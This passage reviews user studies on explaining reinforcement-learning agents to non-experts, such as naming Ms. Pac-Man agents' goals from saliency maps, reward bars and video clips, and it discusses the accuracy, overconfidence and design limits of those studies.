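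Action prediction is easy to score, but people may be right by chance, and one action reveals little about an episode of several hundred. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking about the agent's next subgoal instead. But they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true subgoal, so researchers might have to label the subgoals by hand. Researchers could also ask people what change in the situation would make the agent act differently.

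When people predict a whole route, marking it simply right or wrong hides how far off they were. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, therefore also measures

regret = reward of the best route − reward of the predicted route

With the door locked, A's best route is worth 0.531. Predicting that A will step right and then turn back gives a regret of 0.531 − 0.430 = 0.101, and predicting that A will walk to the locked door and stay there gives a regret of 0.531. But the measure only suits agents that act optimally, as Narayan's robots did. With the door unlocked, the best route is worth 0.81, so correctly predicting A's detour would give a regret of 0.279, while wrongly predicting that A would go right would give none.

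To test whether people see a plan where there is none, researchers could compare A with an agent that searches through possible routes and knows whether the door is locked. Both agents make the same seven moves when the door is locked, so a video of those moves cannot show that only one of them plans. In most comparison tasks, people instead judge which of two agents performs better, and they could answer correctly while wrongly believing that both agents plan. Some observers made this mistake about the cleaning robot, crediting it with calculating a path although it used tabular Q-learning.

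Measuring confidence requires a rating with every answer. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Many studies instead use a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". This can show whether accuracy rises with confidence, but not the exact size of the gap between them. A person who guessed every time and reported no confidence would do well on a test of overconfidence without understanding the agent.

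### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and for each ghost eaten while a pill has made the ghosts edible.
- **Survive:** half a point for each step the agent stays alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each step the agent stays alive, so that it does best by dying quickly.

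One hundred people recruited online saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past decisions | A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
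| Expected rewards | A chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | An image showing which parts of the scene most affected the next action | 22.5% |

With 400 answers, luck alone would typically move a score by about 2 points, so the result for saliency maps is no better than guessing, and the result for the next action is at best slightly better. Only the videos helped people beat chance for all four goals.

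The score for expected rewards depended heavily on one agent. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged about 30 per cent for the other three. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone.

When people saw only the next action, they identified the "survive" agent 46.5 per cent of the time. They chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers across all agents, so this preference alone would have made them right about that agent about 36 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

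With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every agent:

| Agent's real goal | Goal people chose most often |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues think that people and networks disagree about which objects matter for a given goal, so people read the maps consistently but wrongly. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. If everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴). The clearest sign of a consistent misreading comes from the agent trying to lose a life, where 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots" and no other goal received more than 25.

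People also confused goals when they watched videos. For the agent that ate dots, they chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" 46 times and the right answer 41 times. The two strategies overlap, and a short clip may not show where they differ. Still, 44 people got at least three of their four video questions right, compared with nine for expected rewards, eight for the next action and five for saliency maps. About five people would do that well by guessing.

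### Confident and wrong

People rated their confidence after each answer. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident", and "unconfident" includes "very unconfident". The last column gives people's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Share of answers rated confident | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Self-rated understanding |
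|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past decisions | 68% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

Across all four explanations, people were confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, and only 38 per cent of those were right. Of the 48 answers given with the highest confidence after seeing the next action, 20.8 per cent were right, which is below chance. Confidence indicated accuracy mainly for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. The exception was five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right.

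Ratings of understanding were even less informative. People rated the next action almost as highly as the videos, although it led to just over half as many correct answers. They rated expected rewards lowest, but these led to the second-highest accuracy. A developer who chose an explanation by asking users how well they understood it could easily choose one that taught them little.

Response time was not a reliable sign of whether an answer was right either. For three of the explanations, right and wrong answers took about the same time. When the explanation was the next action, right answers took longer, perhaps because people had to imagine how the action could serve each goal.

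### What the videos gave away

The comparison is hard to interpret because a person can watch a video of Ms. Pac-Man chasing ghosts and name the goal without learning anything about how the network decides. No group watched ordinary clips chosen without the search for similar moments, so the study does not show how much the search contributed. Towers had also helped develop the two methods that scored best.

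The low scores have several possible causes. If all four agents would go left, nobody could use the word "left" to tell them apart. Two agents with different goals can also produce the same saliency map, as A and D do. In such cases, people fail because the explanation doesn't contain the answer. But a person who noticed that the answer was missing would report low confidence, and people were confident in more than half of their answers about the next action.

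Towers and colleagues list other limitations. Some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and there were no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents also sometimes chose moves that served their own goals poorly, which could have made those goals harder to recognise.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested explanations in a laboratory with 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which, at each of 14 decision points, it had to attack an object in one of four areas. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, which split each action's Q-value by type of reward, and a fourth saw the game with both explanations.

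Participants predicted each attack before seeing its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier ones. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was also significant (p = 0.012), but the corresponding difference for saliency maps was not (p = 0.086).

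The scoring may have favoured reward bars, because the bars directly show that the agent adds up future points. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. But the bars also revealed a less obvious fault, which was that the agent predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, even though it did so only when it had no other choice. It had learned these values during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. All eight people who noticed this fault had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Of the 15 people who noticed this, ten had seen the maps.

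Predictions were much less consistent. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same experiment in more detail and find that the best explanation depended on the situation:

- At four decision points, at least 75 per cent of people without an explanation predicted correctly, so there was little to explain.
- At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. In one case, a participant without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to weigh the agent's own health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and got it wrong.
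- The agent ignored enemy tanks that were attacking friendly cities, unless a tank was the only enemy left. In one such case, 77 per cent of people predicted wrongly. Both groups with reward bars did better than the others at all three decision points with tanks.
- When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than chance.

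None of the groups improved over the 14 decisions. Many people who saw reward bars predicted the next attack by imagining what its bars would look like, and people who saw only the bars paid less attention to the current state of the game. The bars helped people describe the agent, but Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict what it would do.

The explanations also took effort to use. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who had seen reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps. Seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

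The group given both reward bars and saliency maps could have 24 bars on screen, each with five maps, for a total of 120 maps. The saliency group saw only five. The combined group's poor predictions may therefore be due to the amount of material rather than a problem with combining the two methods.

### Saliency maps on top of selected clips

Huber and colleagues asked whether saliency maps add anything to a strategy summary. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One received the normal reward, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. They then divided 133 people into four groups. Each group saw either random clips or clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, with or without saliency maps as a green overlay.

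In one task, people described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. For the power-pill agent, choosing Pac-Man or power pills earned a point, and choosing any other object lost one. In the other task, people saw two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf.

| What people saw | Average score for choosing objects | Better player chosen |
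|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Which clips people saw mattered more than whether they saw maps. Compared with random clips, important clips significantly improved people's choice of objects, with or without maps, and their choice of player when there were no maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve either choice. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps scored much lower on the choice of objects. Huber and colleagues had predicted that maps would help and tested only for an improvement (p = 0.965), so the result can't establish whether maps did harm.

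The results for the written descriptions were slightly more encouraging. Among people who saw important clips, those who also had maps scored 2.13 on average and those without maps scored 1.50, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). People with maps more often wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. Important clips helped people identify the agents' goals, such as eating power pills.

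Comments from participants in pilot studies show how some misread the maps. An agent that had not yet learned which information was important had highlighting spread over the screen, and they thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information. Many people may not have used the maps at all, since fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. Some found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video.

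### Why the studies disagree

Saliency maps did not help people name an agent's goal but may have helped them describe its strategy, and reward information helped far more in some studies than in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions the studies asked.

| Study | Task | Saliency maps | Reward information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Name the goal | No better than guessing | Above chance, mainly because of one agent |
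| Anderson and colleagues | Describe how the agent decides | Higher scores, not significant | Significantly higher scores |
| Anderson and colleagues | Predict the next attack | Depended on the situation | Depended on the situation |
| Huber and colleagues | Choose objects, describe the strategy, pick the better player | No significant benefit | Not tested |

Maps work better when the answer is an object or a place. Greydanus and colleagues, who planted hint pixels in Atari games, also tested their maps on people without AI training. According to Anderson and colleagues, the results suggested that maps can help such people detect agents that rely on the wrong thing. A bright patch over the hint pixels directly shows what the agent is relying on. But to name the agent's goal, people have to work out what it is trying to do with the highlighted objects.

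The same explanation holds for reward information. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested labelled reward bars on 127 people in a motorway simulation and 159 in Ms. Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two types of reward an agent preferred, or whether it had no preference. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw clips of important moments with reward bars judged this agent correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those who saw such clips without bars.

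These bars were labeled with the reward types, so people could find the answer by looking for the tallest ones. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people saw only the size and timing of expected rewards and had to work out which goal would produce them.

Success on this task also doesn't prove that the bars were faithful. The agents used the hybrid reward architecture, so the bars can include rewards that the agent will never collect, even if they show its priorities in the right order.

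Septon and colleagues found the same gap between performance and opinion as Towers and colleagues. In the motorway simulation, people who saw reward bars answered more accurately than those who didn't, but were no more confident or satisfied. In Ms. Pac-Man, all three groups with reward bars or important clips gave higher ratings than the group that saw random clips.

### Showing the future and combining explanations

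One possible remedy is to show people what the agent will do, so they don't have to infer it. The two explanations about the future scored highest in the goal identification study, but only the videos worked well. Even a video of A or D starting from square 3 would leave their goals just as ambiguous, though clips from other starting points, such as square 4, could show the difference. Frost and colleagues apply this idea with counterfactual trajectories, but the clearest benefit came in a test where people still scored little better than chance.

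The evidence for combining explanations is mixed. In Amitai and colleagues' study, people judged an agent's priorities best when they saw both reward bars and a video of the alternative action. People in the strategy game wrote better descriptions with both explanations, but made worse predictions in some situations. Septon and colleagues found no overall benefit from choosing important moments to show once people had reward bars, although doing so seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together.

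A second explanation is more likely to help if it supplies something the first lacks, as a video does when added to reward bars. Adding a hundred saliency maps to the bars mostly gives people more to search through.

### Stating uncertainty and answering questions

An explanation can also mark which of its own parts are uncertain. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* does this for teams of robots that act separately and without a shared clock, so that nobody can be sure of the order in which they did some of their tasks. Suppose a user asks when robots 2 and 4 carry out task C:

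1. The program simulates several runs and draws a diagram of each. Arrows show which tasks came before others.
2. It finds task C in each diagram. If no path of arrows connects C with task B, then B may have come before or after it.
3. It looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates the moments when the robots complete C from all other moments. To be cautious, it counts B as complete.
4. It turns the conditions into a sentence, with "must" for those whose order is known and "may" for the rest.

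A program that explains robots' plans could answer that the robots must finish task A before C and may also need to finish B. It can also explain why the robots don't do a task under certain conditions, and what they do after a task. In user studies, the explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about the robots. To test whether the word "may" reduces overconfidence, researchers would have to compare how confident people are after reading the same explanations with and without it.

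The word "must" can also mislead, because in this method it describes what happened in the simulated runs, not what the task requires. Agent A always has the key when it opens the door, even if the door is unlocked. An explanation based only on such runs would say that A must have the key, and a user would probably conclude that the door was locked.

Letting people ask for explanations could reduce how much they have to read. Anderson and colleagues recommend explanations on demand, because people needed no help with some decisions and different kinds of help with others, but they did not test this recommendation. The best evidence comes from ASQ-IT. People who used it to search for their own clips found faults better than people who saw a fixed summary. But overconfidence makes on-demand explanations less useful, since people who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to ask.

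### Teaching with wrong examples

Narayan borrowed a method from mathematics teaching, in which pupils find and correct the mistake in a worked example. The study used two simulated robots. One was a taxi that delivered packages and tried to avoid mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to make its moves cheaper. People first watched demonstrations of the robots' best routes and then answered practice questions in one of three ways:

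- The control group predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group predicted the route and explained their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

The wrong routes came from common mistakes by participants in an earlier study. For example, many people had sent the taxi through mud because they underestimated the penalty for mud relative to extra moves. Everyone who answered a practice question incorrectly saw the right route beside their own.

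Thirty-nine people took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The method had no significant effect on the number of correct routes or on regret in either test. It also had no significant effect on how much people felt they had learned or how demanding they found the task.

The thesis nevertheless suggests that wrong examples and self-explanation improve memory, because both groups gave more correct routes in the second test while the control group gave fewer. These differences were not significant (p = 0.590 for correct routes and 0.234 for regret). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group didn't return, and those who did may have been more interested or attentive. The study does not show that either method improves memory, though it was too small to rule out a useful effect.

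Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly discussed the costs and rewards behind the robot's route, much as the inverse planning account would predict. These 15 generally did better in both tests than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. This could mean that thinking about rewards helps, or that people who were already good at the task tended to think that way. Only two people mainly copied demonstrations, so the comparison between styles of explanation is very uncertain.
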